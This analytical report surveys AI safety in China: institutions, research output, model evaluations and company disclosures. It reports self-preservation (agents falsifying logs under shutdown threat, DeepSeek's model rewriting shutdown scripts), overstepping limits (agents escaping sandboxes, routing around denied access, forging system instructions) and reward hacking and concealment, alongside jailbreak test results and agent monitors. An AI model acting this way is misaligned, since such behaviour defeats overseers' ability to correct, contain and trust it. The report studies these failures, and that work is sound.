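CnAISDA's influence on China's leaders is harder to establish. Singer and colleagues suggest that Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch, may reflect the group's thinking. But Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo that day, is not among the CnAISDA leaders they name, and the Third Plenum had called for AI oversight before CnAISDA existed.

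### CnAISDA since its launch

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Concordia AI reported. Its panels covered subjects such as how countries could verify that others are keeping an AI agreement. Elmgren and colleagues think these ideas were new to many in the audience. CnAISDA also reissued voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget.

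A year later, ChinaTalk still described it as a network of people who already worked elsewhere. Its leaders have remained active abroad, but often under other affiliations. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee for a report on research priorities by Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *Singapore Consensus 2026*. The report lists them under their universities and laboratories, and states that contributors spoke as individuals. Trade officials led the formal AI dialogue that the United States and China opened in September 2026.

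These experts had foreign contacts long before CnAISDA existed. The network gave foreign institutes that want to deal with China an official point of contact, which is useful but doesn't make any Chinese model safer.

### The bodies that test and study AI

The research and testing take place inside the member institutions and a few others. Most of them have another main job.

| Body | Tie to the state | Main job | Safety work |
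|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Serves the Beijing municipality | AI safety and governance | Appears to test Chinese models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Supporting China's AI industry; building models | Benchmarks, a risk framework, tools for monitoring agents |
| BAAI | Funded by Beijing's government and the science ministry | Building models; bringing researchers together | Model tests, conferences, talks with foreign scientists |
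| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Research and testing for industry | Regular safety tests of commercial models |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | State-backed, with close links to the military | Computing power for research | Some technical papers, for example on watermarking models |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Part of the national academy | Scientific research | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics and safety |

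Beijing-AISI is the only one on this list with safety in its name. Zeng Yi directs it, and Singer and colleagues describe it as something like an AI safety institute for the city. Zeng is among the Chinese scientists most worried about extreme risk. He signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he warned the UN Security Council about extinction in July of that year. He also sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. He therefore has both the motive and the connections to press for work on loss of control, but a city institute has no obvious power over companies elsewhere in China.

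The Shanghai AI Laboratory produces the most safety research. ChinaTalk credits it with about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese work on frontier safety. It has a program on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. It also develops the InternLM family of models, so its safety team competes for resources with colleagues working to make AI more capable.

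In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues considered this a significant step, because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software that the British institute had developed. This saved the laboratory a good deal of work and made its methods easier for foreigners to understand.

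BAAI's best-known contribution is bringing people together, through its annual conference and a series of dialogues it has helped organize, in which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. That role became harder in March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage Americans from scientific discussion with BAAI, even though it doesn't forbid it. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

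CAICT comes closest to the British institute's testing role. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, its platform has tested models for gender bias and violations of "public order and morality," as well as for "anti-human inclinations" and demands for rights. CAICT has found serious safety problems in Chinese models, but it anonymizes most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This lets developers use the findings to fix their models without embarrassment, but customers and foreign governments can't tell which models failed.

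### How many papers?

The most detailed count of Chinese safety research comes from Concordia AI, which has published a report on AI safety in China every year since 2023. The spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, reports an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that.

Those figures are now out of date. By November 2025 the database contained more than 700 papers, according to AI Safety in China. That is an average of 22 a month since April 2023, but the rate has risen. Roughly 130 papers appeared in the first 13 months (seven months at about 6 a month, then six at about 15). The other 570 appeared over about 19 months, or about 30 a month.

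The newest figure is from the 2026 edition, published in July. Monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). If output in June 2025 was close to the average of 30, it would have been nearly 50 in April 2026.

| Period | Papers a month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from about April 2023 | 6 | Concordia AI's count |
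| Following six months | Nearly 15 | Concordia AI's count |
| About May 2024 to November 2025 | About 30 | Estimate from the total of 700 |
| April 2026 | Perhaps 50 | Estimate from the 60% rise |

The two estimates are rough. If Concordia AI later added older papers to the database or relaxed its rules for including them, the estimate of 30 is too high. Monthly figures can also vary widely, since researchers in this field often finish papers just before conference deadlines. Still, an increase from six to several dozen a month is too large for these problems to explain.

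It is less clear that safety has become a bigger part of Chinese AI research. Papers on large models of every kind have multiplied since 2023, and Concordia AI's figures don't show what share of them is about safety.

### What the count includes

Concordia AI counts papers and preprints to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution. The research has to concern frontier models, which mostly means large models or AI for science. Concordia AI leaves out military weapons and the protection of AI systems from theft or hacking. It sorts the rest into several groups:

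- **Alignment:** controlling what AI systems tend to do
- **Robustness:** making models resist attacks and unusual inputs
- **Monitoring:** testing for dangerous abilities, and interpretability
- **Systemic safety:** wider risks such as cyberattacks and the misuse of science, along with watermarks and deepfake detection

A paper on watermarking AI-generated text therefore counts, although it may have more to do with China's labeling rules than with loss of control. A Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony also counts. Counting only alignment and interpretability research would give a smaller total.

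The rule on frontier models, by contrast, lowers the count. Concordia AI acknowledges that it excludes many safety papers about smaller models. This affects interpretability most, because researchers in that field often study small models, whose inner workings are easier to examine. The rule partly explains why interpretability looked so scarce in 2024, when alignment was the most common subject. Someone who counted papers on models of every size could easily reach a total several times as large while agreeing with Concordia AI about every individual paper.

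Concordia AI also has a stake in the subject. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote the *Time* article "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Concordia AI also works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose papers it counts. But it published its dataset and method for the 2024 report, so readers can check which papers it included.

In 2024 Concordia AI identified 11 leading research groups. To qualify, a group needed a researcher listed among the last two or three authors of at least three of the papers, since those authors usually direct the work. Most of the groups were at universities, including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Eight had a senior author with a major research honor, which Concordia AI took as a sign of quality.

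One of the 11 groups was Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. ByteDance was also on the list, but researchers based in the United States had done its safety work. The work of these two groups doesn't show what the Chinese government wants, although it belongs in a survey of Chinese science.

### What the research looks like

By 2026 much of the work was about AI agents. AI Safety in China described a "flood" of papers on agent security that spring, and several of them dealt directly with loss of control.

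Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, studied what they call "Machiavellian helpfulness." They gave agents tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious, to see whether the agents would put the task before ethical limits. Eight of the ten frontier models they tested misbehaved more than 65% of the time.

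They identified two main triggers, self-preservation and loyalty. Agents that thought they might be shut down falsified logs and hid their errors, while loyal agents bent the rules to help the particular person or organization they served at other people's expense. Models with stronger reasoning misbehaved about as much, but they deceived less and broke rules more openly, offering a justification.

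The scenarios forced agents to choose between failing and misbehaving, so the 65% figure is weak evidence of how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. But the loyalty result matters to any government that wants obedient AI, because an agent can be dangerous when it serves its operator too well, and training it to be more obedient could make that worse.

A team at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena, a system that tests for such behavior. A good test puts an agent in a realistic environment with files, databases and other people. Building that environment by hand takes a long time, and if a language model improvises all of it, the details may be inconsistent. AutoControl Arena uses ordinary program code for the parts that must be consistent, such as files and the results of the agent's actions, and a language model for dialogue and other flexible parts.

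When the Fudan team tested agents in these environments, the weaker ones tended to cause harm through incompetence, while the stronger ones developed ways to conceal what they were doing and made misaligned actions look legitimate. If this pattern holds, visible accidents could become less common as models improve, even while the underlying misalignment gets worse.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory built a monitor called AgentDoG, which reads a record of what an agent did and flags unsafe behavior. It also diagnoses where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory reported that AgentDoG did this better than general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It released the monitor openly in three small sizes, along with a test set of 500 human-checked agent records. A monitor like this should help most with the clumsy failures that the Fudan team saw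 in weaker agents. Unsafe behavior is harder to detect when an agent conceals it, because the record may look harmless.

Researchers at Tianjin University assumed that some failures will get past safeguards, and built a system called AIR to respond to them. AIR detects an incident while an agent is running, guides the agent through containing the damage, and writes a new rule to block similar failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each main step. AIR is a technical version of the emergency response that Xi has asked for, and it covers failures that don't fit easily into any of the incident types in TC260's guidelines.

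This work is recognizably in the same field as Western safety research. Elmgren and colleagues judged in October 2025 that China's AI safety ecosystem was far less mature than America's. The 2026 papers suggest that differences in the problems Chinese researchers study don't alone explain the gap.

### What papers reveal about the state

In 2024 Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, listed the growing number of research papers among the signs that China shares Western concerns about extreme AI risk. The papers reasonably support that conclusion about Chinese scientists, but they are much weaker evidence of the government's intentions.

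There is some connection between published research and government priorities. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues say this keeps research priorities in line with national goals. At the very least, officials are willing to let scientists publish on AI that deceives its users or resists shutdown. The Party can make a subject difficult to study, but it hasn't done so with this subject.

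The state can permit research without paying for it. Academics choose subjects that interest them and that will get them into international conferences, and since 2023 AI safety has done both. Fu Jie told Sixth Tone that some of them volunteer their time, so some of the papers exist despite the state's funding choices. Companies have their own motives; China Mobile, for example, would want to know whether agents can be trusted before giving them access to a telephone network.

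Grant acknowledgments would be better evidence of government funding, because Chinese researchers usually name the public programs that supported them. Concordia AI's method, published in 2024, sorts papers by subject and senior author, not by funder. Even a full count of acknowledgments could overstate how much safety research the government chose to fund. A professor with a general NSFC grant for machine learning may acknowledge it in every paper the group writes, including one on deception that the NSFC did not request.

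The Shanghai AI Laboratory's papers are better evidence of the government's priorities than university papers are, because the state backs the laboratory and could direct its staff to other work. If the laboratory's one-tenth share applies to the whole database, it had produced about 70 of the 700 papers by November 2025. But its director, Zhou Bowen, was warning about loss of control of AI in 2024, so the papers may reflect his priorities more than government orders. The government has at least tolerated those priorities, since he now also leads the working group that writes China's AI safety standards.

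## How Chinese companies and models behave on safety

Chinese scientists now publish a good deal on AI deception and resistance to shutdown, but companies decide how much of that work reaches the models people use. Before launch, a public chatbot has to pass a test that mostly covers political and social content, but no known national rule requires tests for dangerous abilities. If companies mainly do what regulators reward, their models should be better at avoiding forbidden political topics than at refusing dangerous requests.

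### Political answers and dangerous requests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

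These results fit the prediction, but the two measurements differ. CAISI attacked the safeguards against malicious requests, whereas the political measure counted the narratives a model repeated. DeepSeek's political training might have failed under a jailbreak too. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration has told it to assess "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates."

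A fairer test would match political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity and give both to Chinese and American models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses this design to examine whether the difference between the two countries' models is concentrated in politics. The calculation is:

(Chinese − US refusal rate for political requests) − (Chinese − US refusal rate for other harmful requests)

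As an invented example, suppose Chinese models refused 70% of the political requests and 50% of the others, while American models refused 40% and 60%. The gap between Chinese and American models would be 30 points on political requests and −10 points on the others, so the result would be 30 − (−10), or 40 percentage points. A result near zero would mean that any difference in caution between Chinese and American models was about the same for both kinds of request. CAISI's figures can't be used in this formula because they measure repeating narratives rather than refusing requests.

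In late 2025 CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, political questions in four languages. Its answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. The difference is consistent with China's content rules, which cover services offered to the public in China. But Chinese-language training data also contains more of the official view, so some of the difference may have arisen without any effort by Moonshot.

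### What foreign governments found in 2026

More recent tests show that Chinese models can refuse dangerous requests, at least when the danger is obvious. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released that June. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. It also resisted every publicly available attack that CAISI used to try to hijack it while it worked as an agent.

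It did much worse when requests didn't state a harmful purpose. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

Part of the gap with American models comes from how CAISI ran the tests. It ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections that Z.ai might add to its online service. It tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter, including separate filters. The results therefore fairly reflect what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but not necessarily how Z.ai protects its own service.

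Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) met even less resistance from safeguards when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The safeguards hardly interfered with the work. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around the refusals. The two models matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier at hacking. For open-weight models released during most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

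The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder to attack.

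Both institutes mainly study hacking and other misuse, which matter to their governments' national security. Their results provide little evidence about whether Chinese models would resist their operators.

### What testers in China found

Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that tests models from 15 leading developers around the world, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The platform initially covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

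Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched a new version of its platform in July, and by August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China*. A model that refuses more requests can still become more dangerous if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards improve. These trends span the whole industry, so the Chinese government's policies can't be their main cause.

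The most detailed test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed on payment in advance, but did not review or change the findings. Concordia AI still has some interest in keeping developers as clients, but the results aren't especially flattering.

Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails (extra protections around a model). It compared the results with those of the previous version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's safety had improved substantially since the previous version, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points.

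The shutdown result bears most directly on loss of control. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognize this kind of test, so its behavior in real use could be better or worse. Concordia AI also found that the model had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods.

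CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has also found problems. In July 2025 it graded the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in coding tests. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable," according to ChinAI.

In another test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. They called this a "new type of content security risk." Chinese testers thus also look for things that a Western institute would not consider dangerous. CAICT's 2026 round covers coding models, AI smartphones and agents, among other products. Registration is voluntary, so companies with the weakest models can opt out.

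### What companies admit about their agents

Some of the best evidence of misbehavior by models comes from their developers. Colville, the ASPI analyst, read technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found that all of these laboratories were struggling with "reward hacking," in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent might look up the answers to its test instead of solving the problems.

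Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test environment. DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down some of the company's internal systems. Thorbecke notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that calls agents' behavior "untrustworthy."

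Other companies were less open. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but didn't mention that the model tended to leave its sandbox to find answers. When Frontier Security, an American startup, tested Kimi K3 in August, the model immediately went to GitHub. The badly configured sandbox allowed access to that site, so this was much less serious than breaking out of a secure one. MiniMax wrote candidly about reward hacking in mathematics and chatbots but didn't say whether its agents had tried to escape.

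In a comparison published in September, Alibaba found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely of the models it tested to try to leave the sandbox to find answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai and might have an incentive to report this, but it also reported such attempts by its own Qwen3.8. It did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

None of the papers describes an agent that broke through a properly secured sandbox or damaged an outside organization's systems, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese AI might not yet be advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies were discussing. This is plausible, since CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. But eight months is not long, and the agents in these papers were already looking for ways around their restrictions.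 A serious incident may also have happened without the public hearing of it, because Chinese rules require companies to report such incidents to the authorities, not to the public.

### Promises and teams

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through the industry alliance that CAICT manages. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and red-team their models. CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking them.

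The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives some idea of what followed. The institute is an American nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows the three Chinese companies and two American ones.

| Area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
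|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C- | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D | D | D- |
| Overall | C+ | C | D- | D- | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba's best area was current harms, where they came just below Google DeepMind. That area includes benchmarks of harmful output, watermarking and privacy, which are close to Chinese regulators' concerns. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. All three Chinese companies failed in that area, but so did Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral.

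The reviewers found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. They thought the grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, and they called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity."

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that tests thoroughly in private could therefore get a poor grade. The grades also use evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek and several other signs of change.

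In October, Seed, the research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began looking for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The team will audit models throughout their development and prepare for future risks, and outside institutions will check its work, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Chinese state media called Seed the country's first frontier laboratory to establish a safety and alignment division. If that is right, the 2024 promises of safety teams had led to little specialized work on alignment.

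Ten people is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size. Seed has promised the team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, which may matter more than headcount because safety researchers need a lot of computing power to test large models. Outsiders can't yet check whether the team receives it, or whether the team can delay a model that others at ByteDance want to release.

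### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own services but held back the weights until August 28. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more protection first. The company's figures support the concern. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures skill at turning flaws into attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

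A researcher at Concordia AI said that Z.ai was, as far as they knew, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying an open release on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the model itself, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the screening and monitoring. UK AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

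Z.ai's license adds a security review for some large companies that host the model for others, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The review might make cloud providers more careful, but it wouldn't constrain criminals because they wouldn't apply for it.

The delay also gave defenders some time. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public when Z.ai launched the model, and it was still notifying the affected projects about thousands of others, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The volunteers who maintain these projects probably could not fix them all in two weeks. After that, anyone with enough hardware could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws.

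Z.ai created a public ledger to track the flaws but later removed it from its website. The company now says it will publish findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that even a company that wants to disclose information needs the government's permission.

### Why companies behave this way

Official indifference isn't the only possible cause of the weak safeguards. In ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, Colville argues that US chip controls partly explain Chinese models' safety problems, because laboratories short of computing power put building models ahead of testing them. This is plausible, but it can't explain why political content comes first. Preparing for the content test also takes staff and computing power, and companies find both because they can't launch without passing it.

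Chip controls and regulation apply to all Chinese laboratories, yet GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. Some of the difference must come from the companies' own choices or abilities. These matter outside China too. Mistral got the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, although the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation.

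Companies change their products quickly when a rule is binding. Shortly before the rule on AI companions took effect in July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create their own chatbot characters. ByteDance's platform had hosted more than 8 million such characters by May 2024. The companies gave up a popular feature to comply, so they would probably also test for dangerous abilities if the CAC made this a condition of launch. However, Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview summarized by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

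In *Red Lines*, a report for a Washington national security think tank, Remler (2026) goes further and argues that Chinese AI governance is a tool of political control, "not about safety in the Western sense." The contrast in DeepSeek's 2025 results supports this view. The companion rule is harder to square with that view because the rule also protects children and people in crisis.

Companies' good conduct is just as hard to credit to the state. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 and plans a second listing in Shanghai, so it has investors to reassure. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately is also effective advertising. DeepSeek may have wanted an independent assessment to show foreign customers, and ByteDance may need a serious safety team to recruit researchers who would otherwise join an American company.

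Officials may also have privately pressured Z.ai, since regulators were questioning the company about overseas transfers before it held back GLM-5.3's weights. No public evidence connects that questioning to the delay, and Z.ai published the weights two weeks later anyway.

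## How far public statements reveal policy

Public documents can't settle many questions, including whether regulators pressed Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3. Outsiders usually have to infer what the Chinese state wants from statements by officials, advisers and newspapers, and even experienced readers make some common mistakes.

### Who is speaking?

In December 2016, after Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that, according to Chinese state media, China should plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a mass-market newspaper run by the *People's Daily*.

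The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains a scale from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, which the scholar Michael Swaine published in a footnote. The scale ranks a text's authority by its issuer's place in the hierarchy. An editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the views of the Party's Central Committee. An article there under a collective pen name carries less weight, and one signed by a scholar carries less still. The *Global Times* is a commercial paper and doesn't represent even the views of its parent, the *People's Daily*.

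In an essay published on September 30, 2026, Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable, and warned of an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Zeng was giving advice, so the essay does not show that the Party wants to halt superintelligence, even though it appeared in *Study Times*, a newspaper under the Party school that trains senior officials. As Colville notes, Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as the company's goals, and no known rule forbids it from pursuing them.

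Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that even articles without official authority show the limits of acceptable debate. The essay shows that a Party newspaper was willing to tell officials about catastrophic AI risk.

Even a ministry's document may not reflect the leadership's views. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee called for AI to stay under human control, but Sheehan cautions that this was non-binding guidance from a single ministry.

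Statements by company employees are another unreliable guide to policy. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. The post and the supportive comments under it are some evidence of the mood among Chinese engineers, but little evidence of DeepSeek's or the government's policy.

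### One translation among several

Xi's July 2026 speech mentioned risks that follow from AI's use, which official English texts call "derivative." Two specialists in DigiChina's forum translated the Chinese word as "secondary," which is reasonable, but someone who saw only this version might think Xi considers misuse less important than flaws in the models. The Chinese word means that these risks follow from something else and doesn't rank them.

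The Third Plenum's call for AI oversight in July 2024 had larger consequences. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning of *anquan* is unclear, but used "safety" alone for this passage. Many observers expected a testing institute, but China set up CnAISDA instead. The wording "oversight systems to ensure the security of AI" would probably have encouraged that expectation less, though the translation was not the only reason for it.

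### Speeches for foreigners and selective quotation

In July 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments. The statement was a poor guide to domestic priorities, because the generative AI rules China released the same month were mainly about content rather than shutdown.

Statements meant for foreigners can also reveal policy. Chubb and Wang argue in *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* that domestic and international motives for Chinese propaganda are complementary, though scholars have often treated them as competing explanations. Xi's July 2026 speech seems to have had both kinds of motive. His line about protecting the diversity of civilizations was aimed at developing countries, according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's forum. His request for new laws and monitoring systems set tasks for Chinese officials.

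Selective quotation can make the Chinese government look either dismissive of AI risk or alarmed by it. In September 2026 the state newspaper *China Daily* called Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development a "self-serving bid for profit." The same month, the state security minister published an essay on AI risk, and TC260 warned about models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators and escape from sandboxes. Kendra Schaefer argued on the Trivium China Podcast that the dismissive response hides how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning. MIRI's collection of promising quotations has the opposite bias, though its title makes that clear.

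According to ChinaTalk, political analysts in Beijing use company accounts and opinion polls to explain what American AI leaders say, and often miss how sincerely those leaders believe it. Western analysts who explain every Chinese warning as a bid for advantage may be making the same mistake.

### What silence can mean

China's state laboratories don't publish their safety budgets, and the best estimate of government AI research spending left out defense, so a lack of public evidence doesn't show a lack of concern. The armed forces have an obvious interest in weapons that obey orders, but outsiders can't tell how much they spend on this. The missing information isn't a reason for optimism either, because secret work could be reckless.

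An omission is stronger evidence of policy when the agency has published a document on the subject. For example, TC260's emergency guidelines for AI leave out loss of control, and secrecy can't explain that omission.

Accidents are the hardest case because the law sends reports about them to the authorities. The CAC's rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation, sets out the deadlines for incidents above a certain level of severity:

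| Who reports | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 1 hour, to the cybersecurity agency and the police | For the two most serious levels, the agency informs national authorities within half an hour |
| Body under a central government agency | 2 hours, to its own cyberspace office | For the most serious incidents, the office informs the CAC within an hour |
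| Other network operators, including most companies | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace agency | The province informs the CAC within an hour |

A company that doesn't yet understand the incident can report the basic facts first and add the rest within 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving it, the company must submit a full account of the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what it learned. Late or false reports bring heavier penalties if they cause significant harm, while a company that reports properly and limits the damage may be punished less or not at all. This partly offsets the incentive to hide accidents from superiors. Incidents that involve state secrets go through a separate channel.

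The rules do not require anyone to inform the public. Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement either, but notes that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI published its own account. In China, both the developer and the victim would report to the state, and either might then keep quiet.

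The rules may also leave the government poorly informed about near misses. They define an incident as something that harms networks, systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. Alignment researchers would very much want to know if an agent tried and failed to copy itself to an outside server, but the attempt may have harmed nothing, so the laboratory might not have to report it.

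Software flaws are subject to similar secrecy. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) examines rules that the CAC and two ministries issued in 2021. According to The Record, a business in China must report a flaw to the government before fixing or announcing it, and the information then reaches state-sponsored hackers. The state therefore has a reason to keep quiet about flaws that Chinese AI finds, regardless of its views on AI safety.

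Some problems become public anyway. In September 2026 Chinese developers noticed that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was uploading their entire code repositories to overseas servers. Z.ai apologized, disabled some features and published the assistant's code. It said that a security company and a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry had confirmed that the data was gone. The Indian Express article *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* calls this a rare public disclosure by a Chinese AI laboratory. The problem became public because the people affected could see it. If an agent misbehaved inside a laboratory, there might be no outside witnesses.

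### The organizations in between

Most people outside China learn about its AI policy from a few organizations, which often rely on each other. For example, Concordia AI was the source for both Sixth Tone's report that the state had made no major investment in safety research and The Korea Times' figure on the growth of safety papers. Several articles that agree may therefore rely on the same evidence.

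Concordia AI is the source closest to events, because its staff attend Chinese conferences, test models and take part in TC260's working group. It also wants China to take AI safety seriously and other countries to notice when China does. Its newsletter picks out the safety passages in long documents, which can make safety seem more prominent than it is in the originals. Concordia is based in Beijing and has Chinese developers as clients, so it has reasons to be careful when criticizing the government and companies.

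CSET translates whole documents, so readers can check a quotation in its context. But it can translate only a fraction of what China publishes, and it chooses texts with American security and technology policy in mind. The Carnegie Endowment mainly contributes Sheehan's knowledge of the bureaucracy, which comes from Chinese sources and fieldwork. But the people willing to talk to an American researcher are probably more interested in international cooperation than their colleagues, and few are likely to work for the security services.

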